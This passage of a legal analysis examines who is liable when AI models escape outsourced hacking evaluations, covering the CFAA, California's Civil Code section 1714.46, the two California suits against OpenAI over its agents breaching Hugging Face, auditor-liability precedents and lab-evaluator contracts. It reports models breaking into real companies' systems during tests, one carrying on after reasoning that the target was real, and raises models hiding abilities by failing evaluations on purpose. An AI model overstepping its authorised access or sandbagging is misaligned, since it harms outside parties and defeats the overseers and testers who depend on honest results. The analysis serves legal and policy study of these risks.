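Two labs' models seem to have attacked the company with the matching domain, so the company might not be able to show which lab's model caused which loss. A 1948 California case, *Summers v. Tice*, could help it. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, who couldn't prove which of them had hit him in the eye, so the court required each of the two to prove that he hadn't. A court might do the same with the two labs if both had been careless. The company would have less need of this rule in a claim against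 Irregular, because both models had used Irregular's test environment.

### Hacking statutes

Hacking statutes could fill some of these gaps, because they protect data directly and don't depend on the contractor rule. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which imposes both criminal and civil liability, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains. California's is section 502 of its Penal Code. Both let a victim sue for compensation.

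| | CFAA | California section 502 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Usually intentional access without authorisation | Knowing access without permission |
| Liability for causing access | Mainly for sending harmful code | Yes, in express terms |
| Minimum loss for a civil claim | Usually $5,000 within a year | None |
| Time limit | Two years from the act or discovery of the damage | Three years from the act or discovery of the damage |
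| Negligent design of software | No civil claim | No such exclusion |

The company could easily have spent $5,000 investigating the break-in and restoring its data, and both costs count towards the federal minimum. It would be much harder to show that Irregular or Anthropic intentionally or knowingly entered the company's computers. They wanted the model to break into a mock network that they were entitled to attack, and they didn't know that it could reach anything else.

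*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raised the same problem soon after the first disclosures. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have known the facts that made its conduct criminal, but not to have known that the conduct was illegal. A company that honestly believed its network was sealed would lack that knowledge of the facts.

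The model's own knowledge may not be enough. Opus 4.7 carried on after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. If a human employee had realised this, a court would normally attribute the knowledge to the employer. But American agency law has traditionally treated a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent with knowledge of its own.

In early August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, ruled that the one "accessing" a computer under the CFAA is a person and not the AI tool, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). In a contractor's test, it is difficult to work out which person that is. It could be whoever started the run, whoever wrote the prompt or whoever supplied the model, and these people may work for different companies.

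A plaintiff could instead argue wilful blindness, which courts often treat as equivalent to knowledge. The US Supreme Court has described it as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Ignoring repeated alerts might meet that description, but forgetting to check a connection does not. The argument therefore fits OpenAI's internal test better than it fits what is known about Irregular's.

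The CFAA also rules out civil claims for negligent software design. An outsider that accused a lab of training a reckless model would have to explain why this exclusion does not apply.

Congress could change some of this. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. That term will be useful after an outsourced test only if it is clear whether the operator is the lab, the evaluator or both. Britain has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, notes that the UK's hacking law dates from 1990 and asks whether releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly should be an offence.

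Some outsiders may have a simpler claim for breach of contract. According to Lowenstein Sandler, this may be the most immediate legal claim when a model breaks a platform's terms of use. GitHub reportedly confirmed that the activity in AISI's test had violated its terms. A contract claim could help a platform on which a model opens an account, but it is unlikely to help a company whose database the model entered through a security hole.

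### What a client can authorise

The lab's permission to run a test may not protect the evaluator. The 2019 arrest of two security testers in Iowa shows how limited a client's permission can be.

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a firm that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test its security. One night in September, they broke into the courthouse in Dallas County and set off the alarm. They showed the deputies who responded a letter confirming the job. The county sheriff had them arrested anyway, because the county owned the building and he didn't accept that the state could authorise anyone to break into it. The two men spent the night in jail on burglary charges.

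The client, the state court administration, made things worse for the two men by saying that it hadn't intended the work to include forced entry, although the contract documents allowed physical attacks such as picking locks. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The men later sued the county and the sheriff over the arrest, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay $600,000 to settle. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the state's permission had been valid.

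An evaluator has less protection than the Coalfire testers in one important way, because the state courts at least used the courthouse, whereas Anthropic had no connection to the database its model entered. A lab can authorise an attack on its own systems or on a network built for the test, but an attack on an outsider's systems needs the outsider's permission.

The evaluator is in a better position on intent than DeMercurio and Wynn were. They entered the courthouse on purpose, while nobody at Irregular seems to have known that the model was attacking a real company.

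### California's rule on autonomous AI

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in effect since January 1, 2026, neither Anthropic nor Irregular can defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The section took effect before all of the 2026 incidents. Its wording covers both sides of an outsourced test, since Anthropic developed the model and Irregular used it, or at least gave it tools and a task. If California law applies, neither company could use the model's independence as a defense.

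The section removes one defence but doesn't create a new right to sue. The company would still have to prove every part of a negligence claim, or prove knowledge under section 502. Defendants can still bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault.

That last point barely affects the dispute between lab and evaluator. Anthropic could not blame its model, but it could blame Irregular for the open connection, and Irregular could blame Anthropic for the prompt. Each might also try to revive the autonomy argument by saying that no reasonable company would have foreseen a model behaving this way. Courts will have to decide how much of that argument to allow, and if they allow it freely, the section could have little effect.

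### The two suits against OpenAI

The first two cases to test some of these ideas concern an AI test involving Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the test itself, so neither case involves an outside evaluator. Neither seems to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

#### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

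LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing others to access them. To establish knowledge, it says that OpenAI's AI agents acted knowingly and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also criticises OpenAI for disabling cyber safeguards and giving the agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. It cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

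Only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can claim compensation under section 502, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff seek an order against unlawful business practices but not damages. LASST must still show a loss of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association, but OpenAI could argue that informing the public about AI risks is LASST's usual work.

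Hugging Face, the victim with the best evidence and the clearest losses, has chosen not to sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and suggested that there were structural reasons for its inaction. OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit".

#### The Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

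The California Attorney General's case depends less on showing that somebody at OpenAI knew about the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

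The complaint and OpenAI's published timeline differ on how OpenAI discovered the problem, which may matter. OpenAI says that it detected suspicious activity itself on July 19. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. A later discovery would suggest that OpenAI knew less during the incident, but also that its monitoring was worse.

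Public nuisance is a flexible claim, but the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company is a private injury. The state would presumably point to the other incidents, which reached a code repository, an information site and Australian government websites.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

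#### What the cases could settle about contractors

A ruling on section 1714.46 would apply to evaluators as well as labs. A decision that removing safeguards can amount to "causing" unauthorised access, or that an escape during a hacking test is foreseeable, would also apply to both. If the Attorney General wins on deception, a lab that publicly promises secure testing might also risk liability for what happens in its contractors' environments.

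The order LASST wants could cover outsourced tests directly, because it would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation through agents it develops. OpenAI develops its models even when someone else tests them.

But OpenAI chose the safeguards, the environment and the monitoring in the Hugging Face test. So the courts in these cases are unlikely to decide who is liable when a lab makes one of those choices and an evaluator makes the others, or whether the contractor rule protects the lab. Neither plaintiff is seeking compensation for Hugging Face, so the courts also won't decide how to measure an outsider's loss. A settlement would leave even the shared questions open.

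### Models still in testing in the EU

European law wouldn't give the hacked company a much easier claim. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape from a mock network doesn't fit that definition well.

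The Act arguably still covers some pre-release tests. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and under the European Commission's guidelines these duties apply throughout the model's life. The argument is weaker for a research model that the lab never releases, such as the one that scanned 9,000 targets. A clear breach could lead to a fine, but even then the Act gives the victim no right to compensation.

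Under the new Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation without proving carelessness, and software counts as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which would usually protect a lab whose model was still in testing. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so a company could not claim under it for a damaged business database.

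The company would therefore have to rely on the ordinary tort law of an EU country, normally the one where the damage occurred. French law is fairly open to claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, while Germany's general negligence rule mostly requires harm to a protected interest such as property. People whose personal data the model had copied might do better than the company, because the EU's data protection law gives them their own right to compensation.

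## Who is liable when a test misses a danger

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The lab quotes this finding in its public safety report and releases the model with light safeguards. Six months later, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital loses money, and a patient is injured when treatment stops. An investigation finds that a more careful test would have revealed the model's ability.

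The hospital and the patient would have a much weaker claim against the evaluator than a company whose database a model had entered during a test. No court appears to have decided a claim like theirs against an AI evaluator. But for about a century, courts have ruled on what auditors, surveyors and certifiers owe to people who never hired them, and they have usually found that nothing is owed when the loss was only financial.

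### Why auditors owe outsiders so little

Cardozo (1931), then chief judge of New York's highest court, gave the best-known explanation in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that depended heavily on loans. They certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of more than $1 million and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. But Stern was insolvent. An employee had added about $707,000 of invented sales to the ledger, and the auditors included them without checking. Ultramares, a finance company that had insisted on certified accounts before lending to Stern, lost money when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded it $187,576.

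Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but he rejected the negligence claim. If auditors owed a duty of care to every lender, he reasoned, one slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Touche didn't know who would see the 32 copies or how much those people would lend. Cardozo contrasted this with an earlier case in which public weighers certified the weight of some beans and gave the buyer a copy. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for overpaying, because the certificate's purpose was to inform that buyer.

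Cardozo left auditors liable to lenders for fraud, which includes claiming to know something they don't. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched Stern's books. A jury could find that nobody had checked, so he ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts is somewhat more generous to outsiders. It covers professionals who carelessly supply false information to guide other people's business decisions. They can be liable for the financial loss of someone who justifiably relied on the information, under two conditions:

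- The person belongs to a limited group that the professional means to inform, or knows the client will inform.
- The loss comes from the transaction that the information was meant to influence, or a very similar one.

An auditor who knows that a client needs accounts for a bank loan could therefore be liable to the bank without knowing its name. Tennessee courts use section 552 as their guiding principle for such claims. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the Supreme Court of California adopted it too, but held that auditors owe no general duty of care to anyone except the client. The court thought a wider duty would expose auditors to liability far out of proportion to their fault. It also expected lenders and investors to be able to protect themselves, for example by paying for their own audit.

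English judges reached a similar result by considering what an audit is for. Caparo Industries bought shares in a company called Fidelity, relying partly on its audited accounts, and then took it over. The accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Fidelity had lost more than £400,000, according to E-lawresources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*.

The House of Lords, in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), ruled for the auditors without deciding whether they had been careless. To recover a purely financial loss, a claimant had to be someone the auditors knew would receive their statement, and had to have relied on it for a specific purpose the auditors knew about. The judges held that Parliament required company audits so that shareholders could exercise their rights together at general meetings, not so that anyone could decide which shares to buy. Caparo therefore lost, even though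 it already owned some Fidelity shares when it bought the rest.

### When someone is physically hurt

Courts are more willing to make a careless checker pay for a physical injury. Under section 324A of the Restatement, someone who performs a service carelessly can be liable for physical harm to a third party if they should have recognised that the service was necessary for the third party's protection. The client's reliance on the service can be enough, even if the victim didn't rely on it. In 1969, a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval.

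Two English cases from the 1990s show the difference. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor allowed a ship with a cracked hull to sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because it was an independent non-profit working for safety at sea. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had approved a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

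Non-profit evaluators such as METR could rely on the first case if someone sued them in England over a financial loss, but it would help them much less if an injured patient sued.

### The PIP breast implants

The main modern litigation about a certifier concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants around the world. EU law required PIP to have a notified body approve its quality system, and PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. From late 2002, PIP secretly filled many of its implants with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

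French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* puts the number of victims at around 400,000. Since PIP couldn't pay them, many sued TÜV.

#### The EU court's ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that certification existed to get products approved for sale, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

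In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed about the purpose of certification, saying it was to protect the people who use the product. It still gave certifiers a fairly limited duty. They don't generally have to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records, but they must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a product may break the rules.

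The court left each country to decide whether a certifier that fails in this duty must compensate patients. It added that requiring certifiers to carry liability insurance doesn't by itself give victims a right to claim compensation. The same reasoning presumably applies to the insurance requirement for notified bodies in the EU's AI Act.

#### What the French courts did

National courts then reached very different results. Courts in Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain dismissed the claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*. The French courts reversed their position more than once.

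A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and TÜV had to pay €5.8 million in advances to about 1,700 women. An appeal court cleared TÜV two years later and the women had to repay the money, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reported. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

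Other women brought separate cases, which reached the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence. The court held TÜV liable and accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents didn't prove that they had the certified model.

The Cour de cassation (2023) upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and its records showed that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. The judges agreed that this obvious anomaly justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The auditors could also have asked the gel's supplier how much it had delivered. The judges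 held a French TÜV company liable too, for its part in the audits as a subcontractor.

How much TÜV owes is less clear. In February 2023, Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* reported awards averaging €16,555 to a group of 13 women. Three months later, the Cour de cassation quashed the Aix court's ruling on which losses TÜV had to cover. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The case then went to an appeal court in Lyon.

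TÜV still denies that it was at fault. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland describes itself as a victim of a sophisticated fraud and argues that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. But Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, cite two more rulings from 2024 in which the Cour de cassation accepted that the certifier could be liable.

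### An evaluator quoted in a lab's safety report

#### Who relied on the findings

The hospital in the opening example would probably lose a claim against the evaluator for its financial losses, because it never read the safety report and so didn't rely on it. The lab did rely on the evaluator's findings when it decided to release the model, but the lab is the evaluator's client.

A business that bought access to the model after reading the findings would have a better argument. But it would still resemble the lenders in *Ultramares*, because anyone can read a report on the internet. Its claim would be much stronger if the evaluator had known that the lab wanted to use the findings to persuade that particular customer.

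The injured patient could sue the evaluator under section 324A, since the lab's reliance on the evaluator may be enough to support the claim and a dangerous-capability test is meant to protect people like the patient. This is probably the best claim under American law when a test misses a danger. The evaluator would reply that it had agreed only to measure the model, and that protecting the public was the lab's job.

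A government tester would be even harder to sue. In 1984, the US Supreme Court blocked claims against the Federal Aviation Administration over aircraft it had certified after limited spot checks. The Court held that Congress had not allowed lawsuits over policy choices such as the decision to rely on spot checks.

#### What a disclaimer can do

Evaluators often warn readers about the limits of their work, as METR did with its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who read such a warning and still treated the model as proven safe would struggle to show justifiable reliance.

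A lab could quote a reassuring sentence from the evaluator's report and leave out the warnings. The evaluator would have a good defence if it had objected to the wording, but a weaker one if it had approved it.

Disclaimers don't always prevent liability. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor working for a mortgage lender failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support. The House of Lords made the surveyor's firm compensate the buyer despite a disclaimer, because it considered the disclaimer unreasonable for someone buying a modest home. A British business also can't use a notice to escape liability for negligently causing death or injury. In the US, a patient who never saw a disclaimer could reasonably argue that it wasn't binding.

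A disclaimer also does little to protect an evaluator that lies about what it did. "We think this model is unlikely to manage a serious attack" is an opinion, which can be honest and wrong, but "We ran the test 500 times" is a statement of fact. If the evaluator said that without having run the test 500 times, or without knowing whether it had, it would be in much the same position as Touche.

#### Who chose the scope of the test

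An evaluator can reasonably argue that it shouldn't be liable for failing to look where the lab wouldn't let it. The lab chooses which version of the model to share and often how long the test can last. TÜV had much more power over PIP, because TÜV was entitled under EU law to demand any information it needed and to arrive unannounced.

An evaluator's defence that it couldn't have seen a problem weakens as the evaluator gets more access. METR's team inside Anthropic would find this defence harder to make than an evaluator with 48 hours and a remote connection would.

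The French rulings suggest that a reasonable test of fault is whether the evaluator ignored a warning in material it already had. For example, a new model might score far below its predecessor for no obvious reason, or write in its chain of thought that it was failing on purpose. An evaluator that reported the low score without investigating would resemble the auditors who saw that PIP had bought no gel. If the model hid its ability and left no sign, it would be hard to call the evaluator careless.

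#### Tracing the harm back to the test

Even if the evaluator was careless, the hospital would have to prove that a better test would have revealed the ability, that the lab would have responded with stronger safeguards, that those safeguards would have stopped the criminal, and that the criminal couldn't have used another model instead. If each step were 80% likely and independent of the others, the probability of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is below the usual standard of proof, which is more likely than not, although courts don't normally multiply probabilities this way.

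The hospital would also have to show which model the criminal used. Labs update their models often, and a later version might have abilities that the tested one lacked. The 6,205 women in Aix lost because of a similar gap in their evidence.

### Why harm during a test is riskier for the evaluator

An evaluator is therefore at greater risk of liability for harm its test causes than for harm it fails to foresee. Cardozo's opinion helps explain why. He accepted that someone who launches an obviously dangerous physical force must keep it within bounds, but he refused to apply the same rule to "the explosive power resident in words". A hacking model with an open internet connection is much closer to a physical force than a paragraph in a safety report is, though it isn't exactly one.

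There are practical reasons too. Harm during a test is easier to trace and will usually have few victims, whereas a missed danger could harm thousands of people.

The difference is probably smallest when a missed danger injures or kills people, because courts are more willing to protect victims of physical harm. But if a model helped someone cause a disaster, the damages could be far more than an evaluator could pay.

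### Should evaluators be liable for more of what they miss?

The case for wider liability is that people who aren't party to an AI test can't protect themselves. The California judges in *Bily* were thinking of investors, who can read an audit, negotiate or walk away. A hospital can't opt out of the risk that someone will use a model to attack it, and it can't commission its own test before the lab releases the model. The EU court's reasoning about certification also fits AI testing well, since much of the purpose of testing for dangerous abilities is to protect the public. An evaluator that owes a duty only to the lab has less reason to report findings the lab won't like.

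Wider liability would do less to compensate victims. The PIP victims needed to sue TÜV because PIP was bankrupt, but a victim of an AI model would normally do better to sue the lab, which is richer than its evaluator and chose to release the model.

The main argument against wider liability is still Cardozo's, that a small mistake could lead to enormous liability. In 2018, a lawyer for the PIP victims multiplied €15,000 by 400,000 patients to get €6 billion, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Missing a dangerous ability in a popular AI model could cost even more, even if the evaluator had charged little or nothing. Juries would also judge the test after learning what it had missed, which tends to make the warning signs look clearer than they were. Fear of lawsuits might also change which tests evaluators agree to run and how they report them.

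Liability can also be a slow way to help victims. The French courts were still hearing PIP cases 14 years after the fraud came to light, and some women had to repay money in the meantime.

Cardozo thought that such a large change in auditors' liability should come from legislators, and Congress made part of that change two years later. The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue accountants who certified false accounts for a public offering of shares. Accountants have a defence if they investigated reasonably, and investors can't recover more than the offering price.

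A law for AI evaluators could be similarly narrow. It could make them liable, up to a fixed amount, for ignoring clear warnings in their own evidence or reporting checks they never made. It would be fair only if it also gave them the right to demand the access and time they needed. Otherwise, evaluators would have to pay for gaps in tests that the labs had limited.

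## What contracts between labs and evaluators can shift

No legislature appears to have specified what an AI evaluator owes when its test goes wrong, so labs and evaluators mostly have to divide the losses by contract. The contract doesn't bind an outsider that never agreed to it, such as a company whose database the model has copied. The outsider can still sue either party, and the contract only determines how much whichever pays can recover from the other.

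The contract still affects outsiders indirectly. It may require the evaluator to buy insurance or keep the logs, and it may determine how soon anyone can tell the outsider about the break-in. A lab and an evaluator could also give outsiders their own right to claim under the contract, but nothing public suggests that any have.

Mack (2026), in *Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure*, argues that contracts now cover some of the risks that insurance used to cover, because insurers have pulled back from AI. But a contract doesn't bring in outside money as an insurer does, so a small evaluator's promise is worth only what the evaluator can pay.

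### Which terms are public

The labs' contracts with Irregular remain private, so the best evidence comes from governments, which buy similar work and disclose parts of their contracts.

The fees are fairly small. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, won a £293,151 contract to provide AISI with about three months of cyber evaluation and advice, according to the UK government's database of public contracts (Contracts Finder, 2024). It won a second contract, worth £459,000, in September 2024 (Contracts Finder, later notice, 2024). Another supplier received £545,000 to design and build capture-the-flag tests (Contracts Finder, 2025).

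One contract from DSIT, the British government department that AISI belongs to, is public in more detail. The *Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services* covers work by the American company Gray Swan Security on AI safeguards and on measuring offensive cyber capability. DSIT redacted the names and dates but left in some useful terms on liability and inspection.

The EU has also been buying tests. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice subtitled "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, and the sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents. Contractors may also have to run red-teaming exercises on demand. The notice contains no liability terms, but EU institutions use broadly similar general conditions for their service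 contracts. The European Court of Auditors' *General Conditions for the Service Contract* (May 2023) therefore gives a fair idea of the terms a contractor might have to accept, though the Commission's AI contracts may differ.

In all of these contracts, a public body is the buyer and probably wrote most of the terms. A leading evaluator negotiating with a lab that urgently needs a test might get better terms.

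### Scope and permission

A scope clause lists the systems the model may attack and the people who can change that list. It can make accidents less likely and fault easier to assign, but it can't authorise an attack on an outsider's systems.

The Irregular incidents suggest that the clause should list the addresses of the test network and name who must check that no fictional company shares a name with a real one. It should also state who writes the prompt and who must approve any internet access. The prompt should contain the same limits as the contract, because a list of permitted targets does little good if the model never receives it.

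Vague permission is also bad for the evaluator. After the Coalfire testers were arrested, their client disowned the forced entry. A lab could similarly deny that the model was supposed to be online.

### Promises about the test environment

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true. An evaluator might warrant that its test environment has no connection to the outside world except the one to the model. If that is false, the lab can usually claim its resulting losses without proving that the evaluator was careless.

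Many service contracts use a softer standard. DSIT's contract defines "Good Industry Practice" as roughly the skill, care and foresight expected of an experienced firm in the same industry. If an evaluator promised to meet that standard, a lab would have to show that a competent evaluator would have done better. This is a reasonable way to judge whether an evaluator should have found a hidden ability, because nobody can guarantee that a model has none. A firm warranty makes more sense for the network connection, which the evaluator can easily check before each test.

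The practices Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to in August 2026 could easily become warranties. The evaluator would promise, for example, that it had checked that the test environment was isolated before every evaluation and had kept the model's access keys outside that environment. Anthropic hasn't published what happens if a tester breaks these commitments, so it is unclear whether the tester would be liable or would only risk losing access.

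The lab should make promises too, such as warranting that its prompt is accurate to the best of its knowledge and that it has disclosed any tendency of the model to act recklessly. An evaluator that knew how persistent Claude Mythos 5 was might have built a stronger environment or refused the job, though Anthropic may not have known this before the tests.

DSIT's contract defines a "Buyer Cause" that includes negligence or a statement by the buyer for which the buyer is liable to the supplier. A similar term in a contract between a lab and an evaluator could cover a false statement about internet access.

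An evaluator might try to excuse a broken promise by claiming force majeure, meaning that the model's behaviour was an unforeseeable event outside its control. The published terms leave little room for this defence. DSIT's definition excludes events caused by a party's failure to take reasonable precautions, and the European Court of Auditors excludes most equipment defects and subcontractor failures. Under either contract, it would be very hard to argue that an open connection was force majeure.

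### Who indemnifies whom

An indemnity can protect one party or both. In a mutual indemnity, each company promises to cover outsiders' claims that result from its own mistakes. When the law already divides a loss by fault, this promise mostly leads to the same result, although it may also settle who pays the legal fees.

The published terms mostly protect the buyer. Under the Court of Auditors' conditions, a contractor works "at its own risk" and must hold the EU body harmless against third-party claims, including legal costs. The EU body compensates the contractor only for losses the body caused deliberately or through gross negligence. DSIT's contract likewise defines a "claim" as one for which the buyer may be entitled to an indemnity.

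Under terms like the Court of Auditors', an AI evaluator could have to cover a third party's claim even when the lab that hired it had contributed to the accident. The terms are ambiguous because one clause makes the contractor's promise very broad, while another refers to liability that the contractor caused. An evaluator would want the lab to clarify this before the evaluator signed.

Under the same conditions, organisations that bid together are also jointly and severally liable to the buyer, so each could have to pay for another's mistake. SecureBio (2026) reports that it belongs to a consortium that won the Commission's lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, leads the group (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). If the Commission's contract contains the same rule, a small member could owe far more than its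 own part of the work was worth.

Labs also ask ordinary customers for indemnities. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's standard commercial terms make customers responsible for third-party claims related to their data or to violations of Anthropic's policies. An evaluator with a negotiated agreement may not be subject to those terms, but one that tests a released model through an ordinary account should check them, because they were presumably not written with hacking tests in mind.

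#### Why a government tester may be unable to promise

NIST, the US standards institute, does much of its work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements. The law allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities under such an agreement, but not money. NIST does not appear to have published the liability terms of its testing agreements with AI labs.

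Another federal law, the Antideficiency Act, generally stops agencies from promising to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. An open-ended indemnity usually breaks that rule because nobody knows how much it will cost. So a lab that gives a model to a US government tester probably can't get the government to promise to cover every loss, even if the tester is careless. The lab could still indemnify the government.

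#### Losses that an indemnity may not move

US courts sometimes refuse to enforce an indemnity because it would undermine the law that created the liability. PLUS (2026), an association for the professional liability insurance industry, describes cases under federal housing and disability law in which courts wouldn't let a defendant pass its whole loss to its architect. In 2024, a Tennessee court treated one developer's breach-of-contract claim as, in effect, an indemnity claim and blocked it. Some courts have still allowed a defendant to recover the architect's fair share of the loss.

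It isn't clear whether courts would take the same approach to hacking laws. A judge could reason that a lab shouldn't be able to break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make its contractor cover the full cost. In California, an agreement to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows the act is unlawful when they do it. This rule probably wouldn't apply to an honest mistake about the network, but it could apply if somebody saw the model attacking a real company and let it continue.

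### Liability caps and their exceptions

An evaluator that earns a few hundred thousand dollars from a test will want to limit what it can lose. It usually does this with a liability cap, often set at a multiple of the fee.

The Court of Auditors' conditions cap the contractor's liability for damage to the EU body at three times the value of the contract. For a contract the size of Pattern Labs' second one, that would be about £1.4 million. The cap doesn't apply if the contractor was grossly negligent or acted deliberately, if someone suffered a physical injury, or if the EU body is liable to a third party because of something the contractor did.

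That last exception matters most for hacking tests. A contractor running them would have a cap on its liability for the buyer's own losses, but not for what the buyer owes outsiders for damage. The European Commission (2013) used terms more favorable to contractors, which also applied the limit of three times the contract value to third-party claims. An evaluator who reads only the amount of the cap could easily miss this difference.

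UK government contracts contain more than one kind of liability cap. DSIT limited Gray Swan's liability for certain data protection losses to £1 million. In another government AI order on Contracts Finder, the general cap depends on the estimated first-year charges, which the government redacted.

Tying a liability cap to the evaluator's fee is convenient, but the fee has little to do with the danger. A cheap test of a very capable hacking model could cause a much larger loss than an expensive review of a lab's paperwork. A separate, higher cap for damage to outsiders would reflect the risk better, provided the evaluator could insure up to that amount.

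The exception for gross negligence also creates uncertainty, and millions of dollars could depend on whether a court applies it. In California, gross negligence means a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. A lab could argue that skipping a simple network check qualifies, especially after the 2026 incidents. The evaluator would reply that it had taken other precautions and made one mistake.

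### Required insurance

A lab can require an evaluator to carry insurance and ask for proof before sharing a model. The Court of Auditors' conditions require any legally mandatory insurance, plus whatever cover is standard in the industry. This wording works well for builders, who have bought similar policies for decades. AI evaluation may be too new to have standard cover, so the clause might require very little.

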